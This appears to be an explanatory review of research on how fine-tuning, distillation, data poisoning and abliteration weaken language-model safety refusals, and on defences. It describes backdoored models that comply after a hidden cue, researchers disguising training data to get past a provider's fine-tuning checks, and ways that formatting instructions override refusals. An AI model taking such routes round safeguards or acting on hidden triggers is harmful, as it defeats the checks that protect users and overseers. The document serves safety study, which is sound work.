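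Instruction tuning by a model's own developer doesn't always produce a safe model. Aya 23 8B, Cohere's instruction-tuned model, gave unsafe replies to 34% of the M-ALERT prompts on average, which is worse than 10 of the 13 pretrained models in the table. On English prompts about kidnapping, 79% of its replies were unsafe, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B gave no unsafe replies. Friedrich and colleagues describe Aya 23 as safety-tuned but conclude that Cohere had not given safety enough priority.

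Li and colleagues at Huawei ranked the older Mistral 7B v0.3 family among the three most vulnerable of the 13 they tested. In their worst-case comparison, Mistral's newer Ministral 3 14B had a harmful compliance rate 40.2% lower than the older instruction-tuned model. The newer model is also larger, but the researchers suggest that Mistral had started to emphasize safety more.

The scores of the safer models depend heavily on what the test counts as harmful. When Friedrich and colleagues left out prompts about cannabis and propaganda, overall safety scores rose by around 2 percentage points. Many of the instruction-tuned models had unsafe rates of only 1% to 3% with those prompts included, so the two topics may account for a large part of their unsafe replies. Cannabis is legal in some countries, and a developer might reasonably allow more replies about it than the classifier does.

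### Hermes, OpenHermes and Dolphin

Independent groups also fine-tune open-weight models, and some regard refusals as a defect. In the Delft survey of 70 models, Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions were usually more harmful than the originals. They give as examples the Hermes models from Nous Research, the OpenHermes models, and the Dolphin models from Cognitive Computations.

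The makers wanted these models to refuse fewer requests. Nous Research trained Hermes to follow instructions as closely and neutrally as possible, without refusing anything on moral grounds. It argued that built-in guardrails risk "lobotomising" a model and cutting off useful lines of thought. The Dolphin models are openly "uncensored", and their makers, like those of OpenHermes, left refusals and moral commentary out of the training data.

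All of these are cases of refusals removed on purpose. It is less clear what the makers removed them from, because the paper doesn't establish whether each parent model had safety training. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that training data without refusals could remove a Llama parent's guardrails. This could only happen if the maker started from Meta's safety-trained assistant. The pretrained Llama had no trained guardrails to remove, so a maker who started from it would have chosen not to add any.

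The survey's design makes this harder to resolve because it covered general-purpose chat models, so the "originals" were presumably the official assistants. If a Hermes model was fine-tuned from pretrained weights, the survey didn't include the model it came from, only an official assistant made from the same weights. In M-ALERT, the unsafe rate for Llama 3 8B was 29% for the pretrained model and 3% for the official assistant, so a fine-tuned version with a rate of, say, 20% would be safer than the pretrained model but much less safe than the assistant.

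The distinction matters less to someone choosing between the finished models, since both are chat models and one complies more often, but it affects what we can conclude about fine-tuning from the result. If the makers started from pretrained models, the Delft finding is evidence that models without safety training are less safe than models with it, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning destroys existing safeguards.

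Even these models didn't comply with every request. Al-Kaswan and colleagues report that the models often gave warnings or offered harmless alternatives, and suggest that some of the parent's safety training had survived or that the makers' filters had missed some cautious replies in the training data. Kissane and colleagues found refusals in pretrained models too, so some of this caution could have come from pretraining, even if the parent had no safety training and the filters had worked perfectly.

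The makers' complaint about guardrails has some basis. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues tried using language models to label the replies in their study, some models, including Gemma 2, refused to classify replies that contained illicit material, even though the purpose was safety research. They also mention that security professionals may need help that looks harmful in order to test a system's defences. These cases support reducing over-refusal, but a model that also helps people write ransomware does much more than that. The researchers add that removing refusals can break licence terms, since Meta's policy for Llama 3 forbids using the model, or letting others use it, to create malware.

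### Abliterated models

Some people deliberately remove refusals from an open-weight model and share the altered copy, which is often called "abliterated". Unlike the Hermes models, these copies usually come from a parent model that did refuse.

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published a test of AI misuse by terrorists that covered 27 leading models and almost 2,500 prompts. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help, while the open models stripped of their safety controls ("abliterated" models) complied with almost every request, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism and directs the test, considers the near-total lack of guardrails in the abliterated models a worse problem than the poor overall results (*Guardrails Under Test*,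 CTC Sentinel, 2026).

The rise in compliance from about a third to nearly all is large, as one would expect if removing the refusals worked. But the comparison is between groups, and the stripped models' parents may have complied more or less often than the average model tested, so the figures don't give the exact effect of the removal.

Tech Against Terrorism also tested 134 models with 627 requests that someone planning an attack would need answered. The National reported that 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and the other two passed provisionally. The models that failed included all 13 abliterated ones.

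The last figure is very weak evidence about the effect of abliteration. If the 13 were among the 134, then 119 of the other 121 models also failed. Even if abliteration had no effect and the two passes were distributed at random, there would be an 81% chance that neither passing model was abliterated. The July results are better evidence because they compare how often the models complied, not just whether they passed.

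The pass mark was probably very strict. If a single usable answer was enough to fail, a model that gave one for every 200 requests would have about a 96% chance of failing a test of 627 requests. Other figures in the report are consistent with this. Users who said they were terrorists intending to commit an atrocity got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers. The 132 models that failed may therefore have behaved differently from one another, and some may have refused nearly every request.

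A fine-tuned model might still refuse people who announce bad intentions but give much more help than its parent model to anyone who claims a respectable reason. A comparison that used only one kind of request would miss this. Tech Against Terrorism recommends testing how models respond when the stated intent changes, and extending refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats.

The National also reported the organisation's finding that safety measures can be stripped from leading models within three days. Because the original developer can't recall a downloaded model, several of the proposed remedies target other points in its distribution. Hosting sites would exclude altered copies from search results and recommendations if they failed an independent test, and would verify the identity of anyone who wanted access. Developers would also filter hazardous knowledge out of the training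 data. If that worked, a model that no longer refused requests would have less dangerous information to give.

### Fine-tuning for other purposes

Most fine-tuning isn't meant to change what a model refuses, and a model fine-tuned by another company isn't always noticeably less safe than the original. In the Delft survey, models that the search company Perplexity had made from Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 behaved much like the originals. Al-Kaswan and colleagues don't say what Perplexity's training data contained, so it is unclear whether the company deliberately preserved the refusals or just didn't affect them.

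Specialist models are harder to judge from this survey because it ranks its code models against all the other models rather than against their parents. A low rank could therefore reflect the developer's usual approach to safety rather than the effect of specialising in code. The survey's requests were also about programming, so a code model might have ranked differently on requests about other topics, such as weapons or fraud.

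### Models distilled for reasoning

DeepSeek's distilled models are a better test of accidental loss, because several of their parent models are known. The distillation was meant to improve reasoning, and some of the parents had already had instruction tuning. The Huawei researchers compared five of the distilled models with their parents. The table lists the parents as the researchers describe them, and the results when the researchers added misleading text to the harmful requests.

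| Parent | Kind of parent | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction-tuned | Safer |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretrained | Safer |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Pretrained | Little or no improvement |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Specialised in mathematics | Little or no improvement |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | Much less safe |

On AdvBench, a list of plain harmful requests to which the researchers had added their text, the Llama model's harmful compliance rate was 58.6%, compared with 7.9% for its parent. The parent was instruction-tuned, and the new training was for reasoning, so the loss of safety was accidental.

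The pretrained Qwen parents had not been through official safety training, so a different explanation is needed if their distilled versions often comply with harmful requests. The most likely one is that the reasoning data included too few examples of refusing such requests. Distillation made the 32-billion-parameter model safer, which suggests that it learned some caution from R1's outputs.

Li and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that distillation for reasoning causes a "systematic degradation" of safety. Two of the five models became safer under the milder kind of manipulation, and one of them had an instruction-tuned parent. More detailed figures for that model and its parent show how the result depends on the test. Both were tested on SORRY-Bench, another list of harmful requests, with reasoning switched on.

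| What the judge checked | Qwen3-8B | Version distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Milder manipulation, answer only | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Milder manipulation, reasoning and answer | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Stronger manipulation, answer only | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Stronger manipulation, reasoning and answer | 36.5% | 37.3% |

Under the milder manipulation, the distilled model gave unsafe replies a little more than half as often as its parent. Under the stronger one, its answers were somewhat less safe than its parent's, but the two models scored almost the same when the judge also checked the reasoning. A developer who ran only one of these tests could report an improvement or a loss, depending on which one.

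The Huawei researchers think that distillation makes models follow prompts more closely, including the misleading text. That would fit the results for the stronger manipulation, but it doesn't explain why the two instruction-tuned parents had such different outcomes under the milder one.

The teacher model may be part of the reason. DeepSeek released its first distilled models in January 2025, but it used an updated R1 from May to make the Qwen3-8B version. If the newer R1 refused harmful requests more reliably, the model trained on its outputs would have learned more of that behaviour. The parent models also differ in size, developer and generation, and Qwen3-8B could already reason before distillation, so the training may have changed it less. Two pairs aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

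The loss of safety doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of learning to reason. Among the small distilled models that Wang and colleagues compared, those whose training data included reasoning about safety complied with harmful requests far less often than the one without it. The Huawei researchers also argue that the amount and proportion of safety data are critical, and that developers should treat safety as a goal at every stage of training.

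### Two versions of the same pretrained model

Developers increasingly train two assistants from one pretrained model, one for ordinary instructions and one for reasoning. The two have the same size and pretraining, so comparing them shows how much the later training can matter, even though neither was trained from the other.

The Huawei researchers found the instruction-following version of Mistral's 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 consistently safer than the reasoning version. They saw this pattern in none of the other families they tested. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next and the July 2025 Qwen3-30B-A3B tended to be less safe than their instruction-following counterparts when requests were not manipulated, but safer under the strongest manipulation. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was among the three safest of 32 models ranked by worst-case results.

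The scoring also counts unsafe reasoning against a model, which could explain some of the Ministral gap. But the same rule applied to the Qwen reasoning models, which did well in the worst-case ranking, so the rule alone is unlikely to explain why only Ministral's reasoning version was consistently worse.

The reasoning version may be less safe because Mistral included less safety data in it, or because both versions had similar safety data and the reasoning training accidentally weakened its effect. The released models' behavior is consistent with both explanations. Determining which is right would require Mistral's training records or an experiment that varies the safety data and repeats the training.

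## Experiments that fine-tune a model and test it again

Outside researchers can take any model whose weights they can download, fine-tune it on data they have chosen, and give it the same harmlessness test before and after. They know exactly what the new data contained, and they don't need to know how the developer trained the parent model, because both tested versions share that training.

The text around the requests has to stay the same too, and ideally researchers repeat the training to allow for chance.

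### Learning to follow instructions without safety data

Bianchi and colleagues started from pretrained models, which had no safety training to lose. They trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection written largely by another language model. They then read 50 of the model's replies to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. Finally, they repeated the training with different numbers of safety examples mixed in.

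| Safety examples added | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 44 of 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe |
| 100 | Harmfulness had started to fall |
| 500 | Average harmfulness score of 1.22 on malicious instructions |
| 2,000 | Over-cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts |

The score of 1.22 comes from a classifier trained on human ratings from 0 to 4. MPT-7B-chat, a released assistant, scored 1.65 on the same instructions. The classifier's training data contained only conversations in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour, and it rated many ordinary replies as harmful. Its scores are therefore better for comparing models than for judging how harmful any one model is.

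The wording of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. The model followed harmful instructions more often when the safety examples were questions, such as how to break into a house, than when they were instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. A small safety set may therefore protect a model mainly against requests that resemble its examples.

The version with no safety data showed a similar gap. It usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the claim. A test of only opinion questions would have missed most of the unsafe responses.

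### Safety-trained models after benign fine-tuning

Those experiments can't show whether benign fine-tuning damages existing safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using two safety-trained assistants, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca and on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for training models to answer questions about images.

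Their test had 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst rating.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
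| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Training on Alpaca raised the Llama model's number of replies with the worst rating from 1 to 53. Both models still avoided that rating on most requests, so they had lost only part of their safety training. When Qi and colleagues instead used a small set of deliberately harmful examples, the share of replies with that rating reached 80% for Llama and 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

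The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Each dataset comes with its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, and they used the same one before and after training. They also set the models to always give their most likely reply, which reduces random variation. For Llama, they followed Meta's recommended training settings and went through the data only once.

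Safety generally fell further when each training step changed the parameters more or used fewer examples. Training for longer didn't always make the model more harmful, probably because it also made the model worse at answering in general. That would be another case of a model looking safer because it is less capable.

The loss was also uneven. In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning came to succeed more often than requests in other categories. A company that retested only a few kinds of request could therefore miss a serious problem.

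### Why safety examples repair only part of the loss

Qi and colleagues then mixed some of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of worst-rated replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The differences between those last three rates could easily be due to chance, and all three were still about four times the original model's 5.5%.

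The two studies made different comparisons, which may be why this result seems less encouraging than the LLaMA results. Bianchi and colleagues compared their models with one that had no safety training, so even partial protection was a large improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, had already had extensive safety training. Qi and colleagues suggest that a few hundred example refusals can't replace what the model learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

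Retesting can reveal accidental damage, but someone who wants to hide the damage can get around it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a hidden cue. Its replies got the worst safety rating for 4.2% of harmful requests without the cue and 63.3% of those with it. A buyer who doesn't trust a model's maker therefore can't rely on a standard test alone.

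### Which benign data cause the damage

Researchers have since repeated the finding with newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though harmful data reduced safety more. Mathematics problems contain nothing that resembles a harmful request, so training can make a model less safe even when nothing in the data looks dangerous.

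However, benign data don't always make a model less safe. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, and the model's harm score barely changed, from 1.01 to 1.00. The study then paired the same harmless answers with reworded requests that the model was more likely to refuse. The harm score was 1.07 after training on the mildest set, where the model had initially refused 6% of the requests, and 2.03 after training on the most extreme set, where it had refused 88%.

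The harm thus seems to depend partly on how often the new data train the model to answer requests it would have refused. Developers trying to reduce over-refusal would naturally train a model to answer harmless requests that it wrongly declines, but this might also weaken its refusals of harmful ones. Adding harmful requests with refusals to the training data should help the model tell the two kinds of request apart, though Qi and colleagues' results suggest that this protection may be incomplete.

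The number of examples also matters. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on between 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples. The final safety score, where higher is better, was 3.8 with the smallest set and −0.3 with the largest. The 100 examples in the other study may have been too few to cause noticeable damage.

The damage can also appear late in training. When the researchers trained the same model on 5,000 Dolly examples, its safety score first fell slowly from about 5 to 4, while its parameters were changing quickly. The parameters then changed more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. A developer who checked the model only early in training could have concluded it was safe to continue.

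### Scoring each training example

Wang and colleagues, who work at Northeastern University in Shenyang, wanted to predict which examples would do the most damage. Their method works as follows:

1. Train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones.
2. Record how each copy's parameters moved. These two movements give a "danger direction" and a "safety direction".
3. Calculate how a single training example would change the original model's parameters.
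4. Score the example by how much more closely that change matches the danger direction than the safety direction.

For one part of the network, the score is

score = (u · d) − (u · s)

where u is the direction of the change caused by the example, d is the danger direction and s is the safety direction. All three have length 1, so each product shows how well two directions match. If u · d is 0.3 and u · s is 0.1, the score is 0.2. The researchers add up the scores from all the parts of the network that they train.

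To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on five sets of 1,000 examples, each set at a different level of predicted risk. The table gives the harmful compliance rates after training on Dolly, with one of the two danger directions they tried.

| Model | Highest risk | Second | Middle | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
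| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80% | 57% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 15% | 5% | 3% | 0.4% |

After fine-tuning on the same number of examples from one collection, Qwen3-8B could therefore comply with 3% of harmful requests or with 71%, depending on which examples were chosen. This is probably a major reason studies of benign fine-tuning disagree, since two teams that both say they used Dolly may have used subsets with very different effects.

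Across all models and datasets, the average gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk sets was 50 percentage points. A simpler method, which used an existing classifier to rate how safe each example looked, produced an average gap of 44 points, though it usually ranked the middle levels in the wrong order. Some examples in these supposedly benign datasets may therefore look mildly unsafe, and removing them could prevent much of the damage.

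The researchers admit that someone could use such scores to find damaging data on purpose. The scores would also help a company clean its data, especially because ordinary filters look for harmful content, and damaging data may contain none.

### Training that holds the model back

Other defences leave the data alone and limit how the model changes. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, combine two aims during fine-tuning. One is to learn the new examples. The other is to keep the model's predictions close to those of the original. The training minimises

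total loss = (1 − β) · task loss + β · distance from the original model

The weight β changes during training. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, or a separate language model that judges its replies, gives each batch of examples a risk score s between 0 and 1. The weight is then

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

If the limits are 0.1 and 0.9, a batch with no apparent risk gets a β of 0.1, so the model mostly learns the new task. A batch with the highest risk gets 0.9, so the model mostly stays as it was.

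The researchers tested this on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by training them on 300 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful compliance rate from less than 9% to about 97% in every model. With the adaptive method, the rate ended between 2% and 9%. With a fixed penalty that limited the changes equally for every batch, it ended between 4% and 14%. Limiting the changes therefore provided most of the protection, and the adaptive weight added a smaller improvement.

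These main experiments are a weak guide to benign fine-tuning. When all the training data are harmful, a method that stopped the model from learning anything would score very well on safety, but a company adapting a model for customer service also needs it to learn the new task. Goel and colleagues report that their method kept performance competitive on Alpaca and mathematics, but their main safety results come from harmful training data.

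*RefusalGuard* tested a defence under more ordinary conditions, by fine-tuning models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The defence protects the internal patterns that a model uses for refusals. It preserved safety much better than standard fine-tuning, and the models still performed competitively on the problems. This is better evidence that companies could adapt a model without losing its safeguards, though one mathematics dataset is a narrow test.

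### Starting safety training during pretraining

Developers might also make safeguards harder to lose by building them in earlier. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses. In some versions, they also marked harmful passages with a special tag.

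The researchers trained the models only on safe text until they introduced these materials. Depending on the version, they did so at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. They then tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after further training on GSM8K. The instruction tuning included the same safety examples for every model, so any remaining differences had to come from pretraining.

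The researchers produced replies both by ordinary text generation and by drafting several at once and dropping those in which the model seemed likely to produce the tag for harmful text.

| Stage tested | Safest start with ordinary generation | Safest start with tag-based filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | After 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
| Instruction-tuned | After 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
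| Fine-tuned on mathematics | After about 20% | From the beginning |

The clearest differences appeared after the mathematics training. A developer who tested only the instruction-tuned model would have underestimated how much the timing mattered, and might have seen little reason to start at 20% rather than 60%.

The model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe with ordinary generation. It may not have learned to recognise harmful material, because its training data contained none. Filtering out all harmful text therefore may not make a model harmless.

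Sam and colleagues hypothesize that the short delay helps because a model needs a general grasp of language before it can connect the safety material to what it already knows. Models that started later also saw less safety material in total, so timing and amount changed together. But the results didn't simply improve with more safety material, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

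The error ranges for ordinary generation come from sampling the replies five times, so they don't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the pretraining, which is a much bigger source of uncertainty. Because every model had the same number of parameters, the study can't show whether larger models would retain their safety training better.

### Poisoned data and larger models

Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns in LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but they didn't measure whether the larger one needed more or fewer safety examples. The best evidence on a wider range of sizes comes from experiments that fine-tune models on poisoned data, meaning a mostly harmless dataset with a few bad examples.

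An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters to misjudge whether certain texts were positive or negative. The larger models learned the error more readily. But in a second experiment, meant to make the models worse at other tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected. Neither experiment measured whether the models gave harmful help.

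Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this on 24 safety-trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi models. In the experiment most relevant to harmlessness, each fine-tuning dataset had 5,000 examples. Most were passages from books, and up to 2%, or 100 examples, were harmful requests with helpful answers.

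After each pass through the data, a judge rated replies to 50 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers subtracted each model's score before training and estimated how the increase changed with size:

increase in score = a + b · log(number of parameters)

The value of a differs between model series, so the estimate compares models within a series. After five passes, b was 0.063 with a standard error of 0.020 (p = 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on the harmfulness scale (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.23).

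The trend was similar in an experiment with politically biased answers (b = 0.040, p = 0.022). In a third experiment, the models learned to write insecure code only under a particular condition. Larger models again seemed to learn this faster, but the difference was not statistically significant (b = 0.024, p = 0.13).

Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, and Bowen and colleagues estimate a 96% probability that its larger versions really were less affected by the harmful answers. They suggest that distillation may be involved, or that the 2-billion-parameter version is unusually easy to damage. Without Gemma 2, the trend for larger models to be more affected was significant in all three experiments after five passes. But leaving out a series after seeing its results makes the remaining trend look more reliable than it is, and a developer can't assume that its own models will behave like the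 other seven series.

### What could explain the poisoning trend

Bowen and colleagues' explanation is that larger models may learn more from each example. This agrees with Howe and colleagues' adversarial training experiments, in which larger models needed fewer examples to learn a defence. If the explanation is right, larger models learn more quickly from their training data, whether the examples show refusal or compliance.

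Another possibility is that larger models lose their safety training more easily. Bowen and colleagues propose testing whether size speeds up the learning of harmful behaviour more than the learning of harmless behaviour. If it speeds up both equally, the faster loss of safeguards would only reflect that larger models learn faster in general.

The scoring may also explain part of the trend. The judge gave higher marks for specific and convincing answers, not just for a willingness to answer. If a large and a small model had lost the same share of their refusals, the large one could still score higher because it wrote better instructions. The higher score is appropriate for someone worried about real damage, but it means the trend can't be read as a difference in refusals alone.

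Damage may also be harder to undo in some cases. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training was less effective at removing hidden bad behaviour from larger models. Canale taught Qwen2.5 models a behaviour that appeared only after a particular cue. When the cue was known, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour, but general safety training without knowledge of the cue failed at four of the five model sizes tested.

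Bowen and colleagues also trained several OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's checks disabled the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on the harmful answers. The researchers later got past these checks by disguising the data, and GPT-4o's refusal rate on similarly disguised requests fell from 94% to 4%. These models can't be used to measure the trend with model size because their sizes are secret. OpenAI may also have changed its checks since 2024.

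### Elasticity and emergent misalignment

Another theory is that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues (2025) call this tendency "elasticity". As Wang and colleagues in Shenyang summarise it, a model sees far more data in pretraining than in safety training, so later fine-tuning quickly moves it back towards its pretrained behaviour. According to the theory, larger models return faster.

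The poisoning results are a poor test of that claim, because harmful examples teach a model to comply, which can make it less safe without returning it to its pretrained behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found that pretrained models still refused about half of harmful requests, whereas the Llama model that Qi and colleagues trained on harmful data gave the worst-rated replies to 80%. The tests differed, but such training probably made the model much more compliant than it was after pretraining.

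Benign fine-tuning is a better test because it doesn't teach the model to help with anything harmful. Researchers would need to fine-tune models of several sizes on the same benign data, then compare each one with its safety-trained parent and the pretrained model that parent came from. If the theory is right, the fine-tuned models should become more like the pretrained ones in general, including in how they word their refusals, and larger models should do so after fewer examples.

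Fine-tuning a model on one narrow harmful task can also make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. A company that trained a model on flawed code might retest only the model's code and miss the misbehavior elsewhere. Canale notes that the 2025 study did not compare model sizes under controlled conditions, so it can't show whether the misbehavior spreads more widely in larger models.

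### Benign data at several sizes

The Shenyang researchers' scoring experiments come closest to a size comparison with benign data. The researchers ranked examples by their predicted risk for Qwen3-8B, then trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the resulting sets. The table gives the harmful compliance rates after training.

| Predicted risk of the data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
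|---|---|---|
| Highest | 55.1% | 28.9% |
| Second | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Middle | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Fourth | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| Lowest | 7.1% | 2.0% |

The larger model complied less often than the smaller one in every row, and about half as often with the highest-risk data. Bowen and colleagues found the opposite trend with poisoned data.

The researchers designed the experiment to test whether their scores worked for other models, so it has weaknesses as a test of size. Risk scores from the 8-billion-parameter model may suit the 14-billion-parameter model better than the 32-billion-parameter one, which could explain some of the gap in the top row. That wouldn't easily explain why the larger model also did better with the low-risk data. The comparison also lacks the two models' rates before fine-tuning. If the 32-billion-parameter model started out safer, it may have lost at least as much safety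 as the smaller one.

Still, benign and poisoned data could have opposite effects. Canale cites research in which larger models forgot less of their earlier knowledge while learning something new. If benign fine-tuning weakens refusals mainly through forgetting, larger models should keep more of them. Poisoned data also train the model to comply with harmful requests, which larger models may learn to do faster.

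Over-refusal may also contribute. In *Safety Offset Learning*, benign examples reduced safety more when the model would have refused the requests in them. An ordinary dataset would contain fewer such examples for a model that rarely refuses harmless requests. Among the Gemma 3 models that Deniz and colleagues tested, the smallest refused harmless requests most often, so it might lose more safety from the same data. Nobody has directly shown this link between size and loss of safety.

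The evidence so far suggests that larger models are easier to damage with a few harmful examples, while results from two Qwen3 models hint that larger models may withstand benign data better. Bowen and colleagues included a version of their dataset with no harmful examples, but their main comparison of sizes averages only over the poisoned versions. Comparing all 24 models on the clean version would be useful, although it consists of passages from books, which are quite unlike the instructions companies usually use for fine-tuning.

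## Why following instructions can win over refusing

When a model starts complying with harmful requests after fine-tuning, it may no longer detect harm, or it may still detect it and answer anyway. Both would produce the same result on a harmlessness test. Some researchers have therefore examined models' internal activity, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

### Competing objectives

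One explanation is that pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training give an assistant aims that can conflict. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued this in *Jailbroken* from models' behaviour alone, and called the conflict "competing objectives".

A simple calculation shows how the balance can tip. Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a harmful request, and gives each a score. Its chance of complying is

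P(comply) = e^c / (e^c + e^r)

where c is the score for complying and r is the score for refusing. Now suppose fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raises c and leaves r alone.

| Stage | Score for complying | Score for refusing | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 4 | 5% |
| After some fine-tuning | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| After more fine-tuning | 5 | 4 | 73% |

The model goes from almost always refusing to usually complying, even though the score for refusing never falls. These numbers are only an illustration, because a real model builds its reply word by word and has countless possible replies.

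Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 answered one when asked directly, and eight when they added harmless-looking instructions about the reply's form that left little room for a refusal. It answered none when they reversed those instructions. The extra instructions therefore seem to have competed with the refusal. But the researchers had no access to GPT-4's internal activity, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect.

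### The first few words of a reply

Safety training may also change so little of a model that ordinary training can easily undo it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96% of the harmful requests they tested with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

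They then tested pretrained models and supplied the first words of the reply themselves. The table gives the harmful compliance rates.

| Pretrained model | No opening supplied | "I cannot" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 8.7% | 1.0% |

People rarely write a refusal and then help anyway, so a model that has learned to continue text will usually continue a refusal once it has started one. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

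The models' predictions fit this explanation. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of pretrained and safety-trained versions at each word of a set of harmful answers, and found much larger differences in the first few words than later. When a reply already began with harmful text, the safety-trained models' compliance rose from near zero to over 50%.

The usual training methods teach a model little about refusing beyond how to open its reply. People who write example replies don't write ones that start to help and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so the training never penalises the text that would follow one.

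If the opening words matter this much, protecting them during fine-tuning should preserve refusals. The researchers tested this by reducing how strongly each word in the new data could change the model, once its probability had risen. The strength of each word's effect was multiplied by

weight = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability that the original safety-trained model gave the word, and p_new is its current probability. The weight starts at 1. If the probability triples, the weight falls to 0.2 for the second to fifth tokens, where β is 2, but only to 0.95 for later tokens, where β is 0.1. So training soon stops changing the opening tokens but continues to change the rest.

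The next table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied with 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

| Benign training task | Compliance, ordinary fine-tuning | Compliance, protected opening | Task score, ordinary and protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 and 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 and 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 and 37.4 |

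Protecting the opening prevented most of the damage, though it lowered the mathematics score by four points. The evidence comes mainly from this one model, because the Gemma model stayed below 3% even with ordinary fine-tuning.

Safety training can also target later parts of a reply. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, the model also lost less safety during later benign fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead presented the safety training in stages, which suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

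### Recognising harm and refusing

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still distinguish them from harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity at the end of the user's request and again after the formatting markers that follow it. At the end of the request, the activity depended mainly on whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to comply. After the markers, it depended mainly on whether the model would refuse.

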